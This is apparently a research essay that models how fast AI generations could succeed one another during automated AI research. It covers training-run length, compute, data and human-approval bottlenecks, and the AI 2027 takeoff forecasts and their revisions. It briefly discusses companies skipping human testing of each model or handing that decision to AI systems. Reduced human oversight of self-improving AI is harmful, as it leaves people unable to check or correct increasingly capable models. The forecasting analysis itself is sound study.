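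These results are consistent with Davidson's view that a training delay need not prevent acceleration. They contradict the idea that intervals between models could shrink forever, though Davidson doesn't claim this would happen in reality. Ord expects generation times to reach a minimum. If each loop then improved AI by the same percentage, growth would settle into a fast but steady exponential, and intervals would stop shrinking by any definition.

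That minimum might not matter for a long time. If training runs could shrink from 100 days to 25 but no further, then by Davidson's count software could double 12 more times, a 4,000-fold gain, before runs reached the minimum. If the minimum were close to the current length, it would matter almost immediately.

### Whether an explosion could take less than ten months

Davidson's ten-month figure is the time the toy model takes to reach infinity, so enormous progress could come sooner. With N = 3 and a first run of 100 days, effective training grows a hundredfold in about nine and a half months. At the recent pace of roughly tenfold a year, the same growth would take two years.

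Forethought's later estimates make the fastest rows of the toy model look less likely. With p at 0.3, N can't fall below 3.3, however high r is. At that N, the explosion would take more than ten months even if the first run took only 30 days. With p at 0.6, the top of Forethought's range, N could fall as low as 1.7, and a shorter explosion would be possible.

Forecasts for a related period are also longer than ten months. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project estimates 1.5 years at full speed from the automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI. The comparison is loose because this period starts before AI can do all of the research and ends at a finite level of ability.

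The best argument for a faster explosion is that companies may not need to retrain. Davidson thinks the version without retraining suits better prompting, tool use and cheaper inference, and perhaps fine-tuning. At N = 3, the explosion takes five months in that version. But the version assumes such gains continue for the whole explosion, which is doubtful. Ord thinks an AI repeatedly redesigning the software around itself would soon run out of improvements if the underlying model stayed the same.

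Post-training could carry an explosion further because it changes the model itself. OpenAI improved its models for about 18 months without a new base model. If AI made that work ten times as fast and nothing else slowed it down, the same progress would take less than two months, and the company could train a new base model in the meantime. An explosion in under ten months seems unlikely if most progress requires new pre-training runs of about three months each. It is much more plausible if companies have already cut those runs to a month or less, or can get several generations' worth of progress from each base model.

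## Compute, data and human work as limits on faster succession

Even if training runs got much shorter, other shortages could delay the next model. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, models need data to learn from, and people still do part of the work. Skeptics of very fast progress have raised each of these limits as an objection.

Such limits can affect intervals in different ways. The next table shows how several kinds of limit would change the intervals from the simple takeoff model at r = 1.25, where a generation is a tenfold gain in software.

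| What limits progress | First generation | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 months | 2.5 months | 1.6 months | 1.0 months |
| Everything takes 50 percent longer | 6 months | 3.8 months | 2.4 months | 1.5 months |
| Each generation includes a one-month wait | 5 months | 3.5 months | 2.6 months | 2.0 months |
| No generation can take less than two months | 4 months | 2.5 months | 2 months | 2 months |
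| r falls to 0.7 | 4 months | 11 months | 29 months | 77 months |

A one-month wait is a small part of the first interval but half of the fourth, and no interval can be shorter than the wait. Only the fall in r makes intervals grow.

### Whether more thinking can replace experiments

A company that automates its research gets far more researchers but no more chips. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and AI models use about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that would take a person a working day. If the models were as good as expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's, they could do the work of about 20 million people, give or take a factor of ten. Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers, so research labor could grow roughly 10,000-fold. Each AI researcher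 would then have about a ten-thousandth of the computing power for experiments that a human researcher has now.

How much this would speed up progress depends on how well careful thought can replace experiments. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson examines the question with a standard formula from economics. If labor and computing power have equal weight and computing power stays at today's level, then

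pace of software progress = (½ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L is the amount of research labor, and both L and the pace equal 1 today. The parameter ρ measures how easily labor can replace computing power. If ρ is negative, even unlimited labor can't raise the pace above 2^(−1/ρ). As ρ approaches zero, the pace approaches the square root of L, which grows without limit as L grows.

| ρ | 10 times the labor | 100 times | 10,000 times | Unlimited labor |
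|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 times as fast | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

When Epoch AI raised this objection, it used −0.4, an estimate for American manufacturing. Estimates for the wider economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, so the top speed could be from about 2 to 100 times today's.

If software efficiency now triples every year, a tenfold gain takes 25 months. At the top speed, it would take 4.4 months with ρ at −0.4, or 24 days with ρ at −0.2. Progress couldn't stay at that speed for long, because ideas would keep getting harder to find and extra researchers could no longer make up for it. Intervals would shrink and then lengthen, at least until the company got more chips.

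Davidson thinks these estimates exaggerate the problem. They come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied by a factor of about two, while automated research could change it by a factor of thousands. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not of workers becoming smarter or thinking faster. Over longer periods, businesses reorganize to use whatever they have most of, and estimates of ρ get closer to zero. Automated researchers might do this in weeks. Davidson also finds it implausible that an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers couldn't speed up software progress even tenfold, since they could design better experiments, stop bad ones early and learn more from small ones.

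Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. A skeptic could object that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs count, and that a company with fixed chips can't run more of those. The number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips. Davidson argues that if these experiments were the real limit, progress should have slowed.

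Davidson's best guess for ρ is between −0.2 and 0, a range in which limited compute would slow progress little until research labor had grown about 100,000-fold. The table suggests that compute would matter sooner. With 10,000 times the labor, progress is 100 times as fast if ρ is 0 but only 15 times as fast if ρ is −0.2. Davidson put the chance of at least five tenfold gains in effective compute within a year, without more hardware, at 10 to 40 percent. The average interval between gains would then be about ten weeks or less.

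### Estimates from AI companies

Davidson had no estimate of ρ for AI research itself. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate it in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries over those years. If companies responded by using much more computing power per employee, it was probably a good substitute for labor.

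Two ways of measuring computing power gave opposite answers about whether research labor can replace it. With raw computing power, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, well above the value of 1 that corresponds to ρ = 0, so labor could replace computing power without limit. But the largest models also grew, so an experiment of nearly that size became more expensive relative to salaries. When computing power was measured by the number of such experiments it could run, the elasticity was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

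Neither result is strong evidence, because both rest on only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no data on research compute for most of these observations, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The second result therefore assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. Epoch AI has since estimated that experiments used 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, nine times as much as final training runs.

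A different approach is to ask how much AI would have to help for progress to accelerate with a fixed number of people and chips. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that a model gains 6.5 ECI points each time effective compute grows by a factor of e. They also assume that software efficiency and total research effort have both been growing about threefold a year. On these figures, each extra ECI point would have to raise research productivity by 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

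By the spring of 2026, AI's help alone was probably too weak to keep shortening the intervals between models, so any lasting acceleration still depended on companies adding people and chips. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in early 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Even if Anthropic's staff had since become four times as productive, as they said in a survey, their productivity would have risen by only 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues call this calculation very rough and think AI's contribution per point has been rising.

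They also describe a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly leveled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, while human work kept producing improvements for longer. The result comes from a single run, but it is a reason not to assume that 20 million AI researchers would accomplish as much as 20 million human ones.

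Running AI systems as researchers also takes chips that could be used for experiments. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

### Progress that depended on growing scale

Part of past software progress may have depended on training runs getting bigger. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives a widely used estimate that algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. It warns against extrapolating its results too far, partly because some improvements work better at larger scales.

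Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where this gain came from. They trained small models with and without individual improvements, such as better optimizers, and used published estimates for some improvements they couldn't test. Together, these improvements increased the efficiency of small models by a factor of less than 100.

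Most of the remaining gain seems to appear only in large training runs. The transformer's advantage over the older LSTM network grows with scale, reaching a factor of 352 when extrapolated to the size of training runs in 2023. A better balance between model size and amount of data, which also matters more in large runs, added a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88 percent of the total reconstructed gain of 3,360-fold.

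This makes measured progress easy to misread. Suppose a company invents nothing new but trains bigger transformers every year. Its algorithms would seem to become about 63 percent more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, even though they were no better than the previous year's transformers. If the company stopped adding chips, the apparent progress would stop too.

According to figures Cunningham and colleagues take from the same research, pre-training algorithms improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier. A tenfold gain would take 68 months at the slower rate and 30 months at the faster.

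This is the most serious version of the compute objection because it could lower r. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concedes that if software progress would be half as fast with constant training compute, r would be half as large, which could very plausibly prevent an explosion. Epoch AI's central estimates of r for three fields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, so halving them would put all three below 1. Intervals would then get longer with each generation, as in the last row of the first table. However, Forethought's median of 1.2 is already corrected for growing scale, so halving it would count the same problem twice.

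The best reply is that companies may have found methods suited to large runs because their runs kept growing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI researchers with a fixed number of chips might look for methods that get more out of small runs, as university labs already do to some extent. Patel and Han's small models give this some support. If their gains from data and from model recipes multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years, or 1.9 times as efficient each year, without any growth in scale. That is slower than most estimates for frontier models but still substantial.

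The evidence for scale dependence is also limited. Gundlach and colleagues used transformers with at most 29 million parameters, so the factor of 352 is a very large extrapolation. They didn't test improvements in data, and they left out reinforcement learning and everything invented after 2023.

Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, or about 10 percent a month. If a new generation came every month, each would have only slightly more hardware than the last.

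### Where better data would come from

Data could run short as well. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for models that are better than they are.

Forethought argues that data limits would slow an intelligence explosion but wouldn't prevent progress from accelerating. The amount of data shouldn't be a serious problem, because software progress partly means learning the same things from less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. Data quality is a harder problem. Developers have improved it by filtering out bad text, paying experts for demonstrations and building training tasks from software that people wrote, but all of these methods rely on skills that people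 already have. Once AI surpasses the best people, it has to create better examples than any that exist.

Reinforcement learning is one way to do this, because it's often easier to check an answer than to find one. Distillation from a version of the model that thinks for longer is another.

A second difficulty is that AI researchers might be worse at working with a new method they had invented than with the transformer. Today's models understand the transformer well because people have written millions of articles, tutorials and programs about it. No such material would exist for a replacement. The AI researchers could write it themselves, but that would take time and computing power.

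Forethought suggests that such problems might make every step 50 percent longer, and thinks it unlikely that they would more than double the length of an explosion. In the first table, a 50 percent delay lengthens the fourth interval from 1.0 to 1.5 months, but each interval is still shorter than the one before it.

Whether intervals keep shrinking depends mainly on whether the delay stays proportional. Forethought argues that the step from human level to somewhat above it adds about as much difficulty as each later step. But if good data became harder to make with each generation, the delay would grow. In the table, intervals would stop shrinking if the delay grew by about 58 percent per generation. In Forethought's median forecast, where the second interval is only about 15 percent shorter than the first, growth of about 17 percent would be enough.

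Skeptics doubt that the right data exists even for automating AI research. Tom Reed, a former GovAI researcher, says in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that much of what researchers know is in their heads or depends on studies nobody has run. Recording experts at work would take months, the first attempt would probably fail, and such delays could lengthen a takeoff by several years. Peter McIntyre's company builds training tasks for AI developers, some of which require specialists in attacking AI systems, and he says there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire."

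These objections are strongest for the period before full automation. Forethought agrees that data could significantly delay full automation, but a delay before the first fully automated generation doesn't by itself lengthen the intervals after it. Once AI does the research, the company can see where the AI fails and build training tasks to address those failures. Experiments also provide a clear signal, because they show whether a change to the training code improves the next model. But these experiments require computing power, so a shortage of data can become a shortage of chips.

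Data could be a tighter limit on skills outside AI research. Dwarkesh Patel expects models to need enormous numbers of expert demonstrations in every field. Forethought replies that AI could develop a better learning algorithm on digital tasks and then apply it elsewhere, just as the same algorithm can master both chess and Go even though a network trained on chess plays Go badly. It estimates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. Nobody has shown that current methods can produce a learning algorithm this good. If Patel is right, intervals could keep shrinking when measured by skill at AI research but not by general ability.

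### When the slowest step sets the pace

Even with enough chips and data, AI might be unable to do some part of the research. Amdahl's law gives the effect. If AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

If AI does 90 percent of the work 100 times as fast, the whole job goes about 9.2 times as fast (1 / (0.1 + 0.009)). Even if that 90 percent took no time at all, the whole job would go only 10 times as fast.

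*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026. If AI did that 26 percent instantly and nothing else got faster, the work as a whole would go 1.35 times as fast. The real effect is larger because AI also helps with the rest.

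One critical essay on AI 2027 used Amdahl's law to question the scenario's progress multipliers. AI research includes tasks such as cleaning data, designing tests and managing training runs, and some tasks will be harder to automate than others. A multiplier of 25 is possible only if the work that AI can't speed up makes up less than 4 percent of the total. The limit is 0.4 percent for a multiplier of 250 and 0.05 percent for 2,000.

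Defenders of the scenario replied that its milestones already include the difficult skills, since a superhuman AI researcher is defined as one that can do the whole job. One of the scenario's authors added that such an AI could still be worse than people at a few tasks, as long as these didn't slow down the rest. The critic accepted that the objection came largely from misunderstanding the milestones, but still thought AI would take longer to reach them.

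Disagreement about missing skills seems to belong in the estimates of how long each milestone takes to reach, because missing skills lengthen that interval but don't limit the pace afterwards. If one hard-to-automate skill raised AI 2027's estimate of the time humans alone would need to get from the superhuman coder to the superhuman AI researcher from four years to ten, that step would take roughly two and a half times as long.

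Before full automation, intervals can keep shrinking only if the human share of the work also shrinks. If people did 10 percent of the work on one generation, 5 percent on the next and 2.5 percent on the third, the maximum speed-up would rise from 10 times to 20 times to 40 times. If their share stayed at 10 percent, intervals could not fall below a tenth of their original length.

The same problem can occur inside the software. Cunningham and colleagues give an example in which training consists of two processes and AI can improve only one of them. If each uses half the computation, cutting the computation for one to zero only doubles overall efficiency. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall until AI learned to improve the other process.

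The reply about milestones accounts for skills but not for time spent waiting. A superhuman researcher still has to wait for a training run to finish, and a company may require people to test and approve each model. These waits add a fixed time to every interval unless they can overlap with other work. If each model needed 20 business days of testing before it could help build the next, generations that depend on one another would be at least about four weeks apart, however fast the research was.

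Companies can choose to skip human approval, unlike the other limits. Competition gives them a reason to do so, or to leave the decision to faster AI systems. Governments could require companies to wait. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* suggests that governments consider requiring independent evaluations before internal deployment, or limiting how much capabilities may increase within a given period. For example, a limit of 8 ECI points per quarter would make each 8-point generation take at least three months.

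## How uncertain the projected intervals are

Nobody can yet measure most of these delays and shortages, so every projected interval depends on guesses about a takeoff model's parameters. It also depends on which equations the model uses, what it leaves out, and what counts as a generation. The next table reuses earlier examples and changes one thing at a time.

| What changes | Interval | Shortest | Longest | Ratio |
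|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition: any new version number, or whole numbers only | OpenAI's releases since GPT-5 | 52 days | 392 days | 7.5 |
| Parameter: initial speed-up of 32 or 2 in Forethought's model | First tenfold gain | 20 days | 11 months | 16 |
| Parameter: r of 2 or 0.8 in the simplest model | Fourth tenfold gain | 4 days | 22 months | almost 180 |
| Form: Davidson's toy model without or with retraining | First tenfold gain | 64 days | 186 days | 3 |
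| Form: the same | Fourth tenfold gain | 6 days | 39 days | 6.5 |

The ranking is rough because the ratios depend on which values people consider plausible. A forecaster can remove the uncertainty about definitions by stating which definition they use. The effect of uncertainty about r grows with every generation, so two forecasters can agree on the first interval and disagree widely about the fourth.

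The last two rows probably understate how much a model's form matters, because they show the effect of an omission that somebody has already noticed. The AI Futures Model left out retraining time until August 2026. Halstead, one of its forecasters, gave this as an example of what such a model can miss and thought there might be others.

### The ranges in AI 2027's takeoff forecast

Kokotajlo and Lifland gave 80 percent intervals for the human-only time that each step would take. The right-hand column converts these intervals to calendar time using the published median multipliers.

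| Step | Human-only time, 80% interval | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 1.5 to 10 years | 8 weeks to 1 year |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 2.3 to 380 years | 13 days to 6 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to artificial superintelligence | 2.4 to 1,000,000 years | 1.5 days to 1,700 years |

The first row leaves out the 15 percent chance that the step takes no time. The 1,700 years in the last row means that progress would practically stop. The forecast assumes no growth in training compute, but a company that got stuck would presumably buy more chips, so the slow end is much too slow as a prediction of real intervals. It still shows that a stalled takeoff has a substantial chance under the forecast.

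The forecast's median date for superintelligence is April 2028, with an 80 percent interval from June 2027 to after 2100. This range leaves out uncertainty about when the sequence starts, because the forecast assumes a superhuman coder in March 2027. Forecasters also disagreed about the length of the first step. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median was 0.3 years, while four forecasters from FutureSearch had a combined median of 0.55 years.

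Kokotajlo and colleagues gave a simpler range, in which progress could be about five times faster or slower. A two-month interval between models could then last anywhere from 12 days to 10 months, and a six-month interval from 5 weeks to two and a half years. Applied to the 13 months from the superhuman coder to superintelligence, the same factor puts superintelligence in June 2027 at the fast end, which matches the simulation, and in August 2032 at the slow end, where the simulation gives "after 2100". The factor of five therefore leaves out most of the slow outcomes.

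### Why the medians don't add up

The median times for the three steps are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.16 years, or about nine months in total. That total would put superintelligence in December 2027, but the simulation's median date is four months later. This can happen because the distributions are skewed, since a step can take many times longer than its median but can't take less than zero time.

Suppose each of three steps independently has a 60 percent chance of taking 1 month and a 40 percent chance of taking 12 months. The median for each step is 1 month, so the medians add up to 3 months. But the chance that all three steps take 1 month is only 22 percent. Most likely, exactly one step takes 12 months (43 percent), and the median total is 14 months.

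A scenario writer who always picked the most likely next event would write the 3-month story, even though a total of 14 months is twice as likely. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, so this effect could have made the scenario too fast. Their own medians were somewhat later than the scenario's dates.

The problem is smaller if the steps tend to be short or long together. If all three were always short together or long together, the medians would add up exactly. The real steps are probably correlated to some extent, since research that stays productive shortens all of them.

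### Criticism of the forecast's mathematics

In mid-2025 a computational physicist published a long critique of the model behind a different part of AI 2027, its forecast of when the superhuman coder would arrive. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) based this date partly on METR's time horizon. It started from a horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45 percent chance that the doubling time would stay constant and a 45 percent chance that each doubling would take 10 percent less time than the last.

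The critic's main objection was to the faster curve. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time, infinitely many doublings fit into 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in December 2028, wherever it starts. Lifland's median requirement for a superhuman coder was a horizon of ten years. Counting those as working years, the two curves give very different dates, even before AI speeds up any research:

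| Starting time horizon | Months to a ten-year horizon, constant doubling time | Months, each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 | 37 |
| 15 seconds | 100 | 41 |

Choosing the faster curve brings the date forward by three years. It also makes the current ability of AI almost irrelevant, since starting with AI 60 times less capable would delay the date by only four months. The critic pointed out that infinitely many curves grow faster than an exponential, and several fit the existing data about equally well but make very different predictions. The critic also found little checking of the forecasting model against data, and places where the written description did not match the code.

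Lifland agreed with some of this but disagreed about method. A May 2025 revision, made after earlier feedback, had already moved one model's median from 2027 to 2029 and the other's from 2028 to 2030. The critic thought most of the objections still applied. In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic reported a bug in how the code modeled AI gradually speeding up research. In their example, the multiplier halfway to the superhuman coder should have been 1.87, but the code used 3.06. The bug had made the median about nine months too early. They added a disclaimer that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgment, which they considered unavoidable because the evidence was too limited to extrapolate from conclusively.

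Most of this affects when the sequence of models starts, not the intervals within it. For example, if the takeoff forecast interpolated its multipliers with the bug corrected, four years' worth of work between multipliers of 5 and 25 would take 149 days instead of 145. The objection to the faster curve is more relevant, because the simplest takeoff model also reaches infinity on a fixed date whenever r is above 1. Its rapidly shrinking intervals come from an assumption that nobody has tested at that level of ability.

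The model that replaced these forecasts is still sensitive to the shape of the curve. When one user changed a single setting so that the time horizon grew exponentially with effective compute, the projected date for the automated coder moved to 2042.

### How the forecasts have moved

Since April 2025, the group's dates have moved later and then earlier. The dates in this table are for different milestones, so they are only roughly comparable.

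| Forecast made | Median or main result | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder in 2028 (Jurkovic) or 2030 (Lifland) | – |
| December 2025 | Automated coder in late 2029 (Kokotajlo) or early 2032 (Lifland), slower takeoff | A new model, which assumes slower gains in research taste |
| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) or mid-2030 (Lifland) | Faster progress in coding |
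| August 2026 | Slightly earlier dates | New ways to estimate the date |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

The April 2026 change came from METR's updated time horizon measurements and from Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which continued the fast trend. According to AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one because Opus 4.6 impressed him. At a constant doubling time of 4 months, the lower requirement would be met about six months earlier.

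In August the forecasters also adjusted the model's results using their own judgment. Halstead thought a 70 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too confident and reduced it to 60 percent. According to AI Futures Project, Lifland moved the dates later to allow for unknown mistakes. A similar adjustment had worked well before, when the older model gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder and Lifland's own median was 2030.

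The group's second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, came out shortly before the August update. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, and AI Futures Project says it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The scenario is a recommendation, so the 2030 date is a plausible starting point for a policy story, not a median forecast. That date is still more than two years later than the December 2027 date in *AI 2027*.

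METR's report then changed the forecasts more than anything else had that year. Lifland and colleagues all concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

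Six methods put the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. Extrapolating research taste at its recent pace, with no further acceleration, gave the second half of 2027. Several of the methods rely on METR's findings about Anthropic or on figures from Anthropic's staff, so an error in that evidence would move most of the dates together. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be.

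Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by November. Either the model was too confident or METR's central estimate is too high, and METR's range is wide enough that either is possible. A forecast that changes this much within three months shouldn't have a narrow range.

### Forecasts of slower progress

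Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts much of METR's evidence but thinks people conclude too much from it. METR's report covers the automation of AI research and contains no evidence about whether automated researchers could quickly build AI that beats experts in every field. That step may depend on data from outside AI research. Tadepalli also thinks extra computing power for experiments probably contributed to Anthropic's acceleration. If so, shortening the intervals further would require more chips as well as better AI.

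In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects full automation much sooner, but is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating. A better model added more research labor than expected, but it is less clear whether more labor can keep speeding up research with the same chips. Davidson thinks a doubled pace rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, but not bottlenecks that appear later.

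The earlier formula for labor and computing power supports this. With ρ at −1, unlimited labor could only double the pace of software progress, but METR's central figures imply that AI has already made it about 2.4 times as fast, more than that limit allows. With ρ at −0.4, the limit is 5.7 times, which Anthropic hasn't reached. If Tadepalli is right about experiments, the evidence against the twofold limit is weaker.

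Some skeptics have also changed their forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Dwarkesh Patel, who had stressed the shortage of training data, now expects superintelligence by 2030.

Forecasts of slower AI progress have a poor recent record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took 6 to 18 months.

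Early progress was also slower than AI 2027 projected. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated in February 2026 that, at 65 percent of the scenario's pace, takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The scenario's two-month intervals would then last about three months, and its six-month interval about nine.

### What would narrow the range

Much of the most useful evidence probably already exists inside AI companies.

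| Observation | What it would show | Public in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates of the largest training runs | Whether runs are getting shorter | No, though some smaller developers publish them |
| Date when staff first use each model | Intervals unaffected by release decisions | Occasionally, as for Claude Mythos Preview |
| Software gains and research effort over time | Returns to software research | Only rough outside estimates |
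| Computing power used for experiments | Whether extra chips explain the acceleration | Rarely |
| Results from larger and larger groups of AI agents | When extra researchers stop helping | No known large-scale test |
| Benchmark scores of released models | Whether progress keeps accelerating | Yes |

Run lengths would help immediately, by removing a fourfold uncertainty about the interval between base models that a company trains one after another.

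Benchmark scores will take longer to show whether the pace is accelerating. If Anthropic's pace stays at 29 points a year, its best score will rise by 14.5 points in six months. If the pace doubles again over a year, the gain will be 17.3 points. A difference of 2.8 points is hard to detect when the 90 percent interval around a single model's score can be 5 points wide. After a full year the difference would be 13 points, which should be easy to see. By then a generation that gains 8 points would take 1.7 months in the accelerating case and 3.3 months in the steady one.

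More data won't necessarily make forecasts more precise. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project wrote that the forecast may spread over more years if automation seems further away, partly because computing power and the number of researchers are likely to grow more slowly later.

A single new release is weak evidence. When a reader asked whether GPT-6 Astra had influenced the August forecast, one of the forecasters said it hadn't, because the forecasting model already allows for more powerful AI systems every few months.
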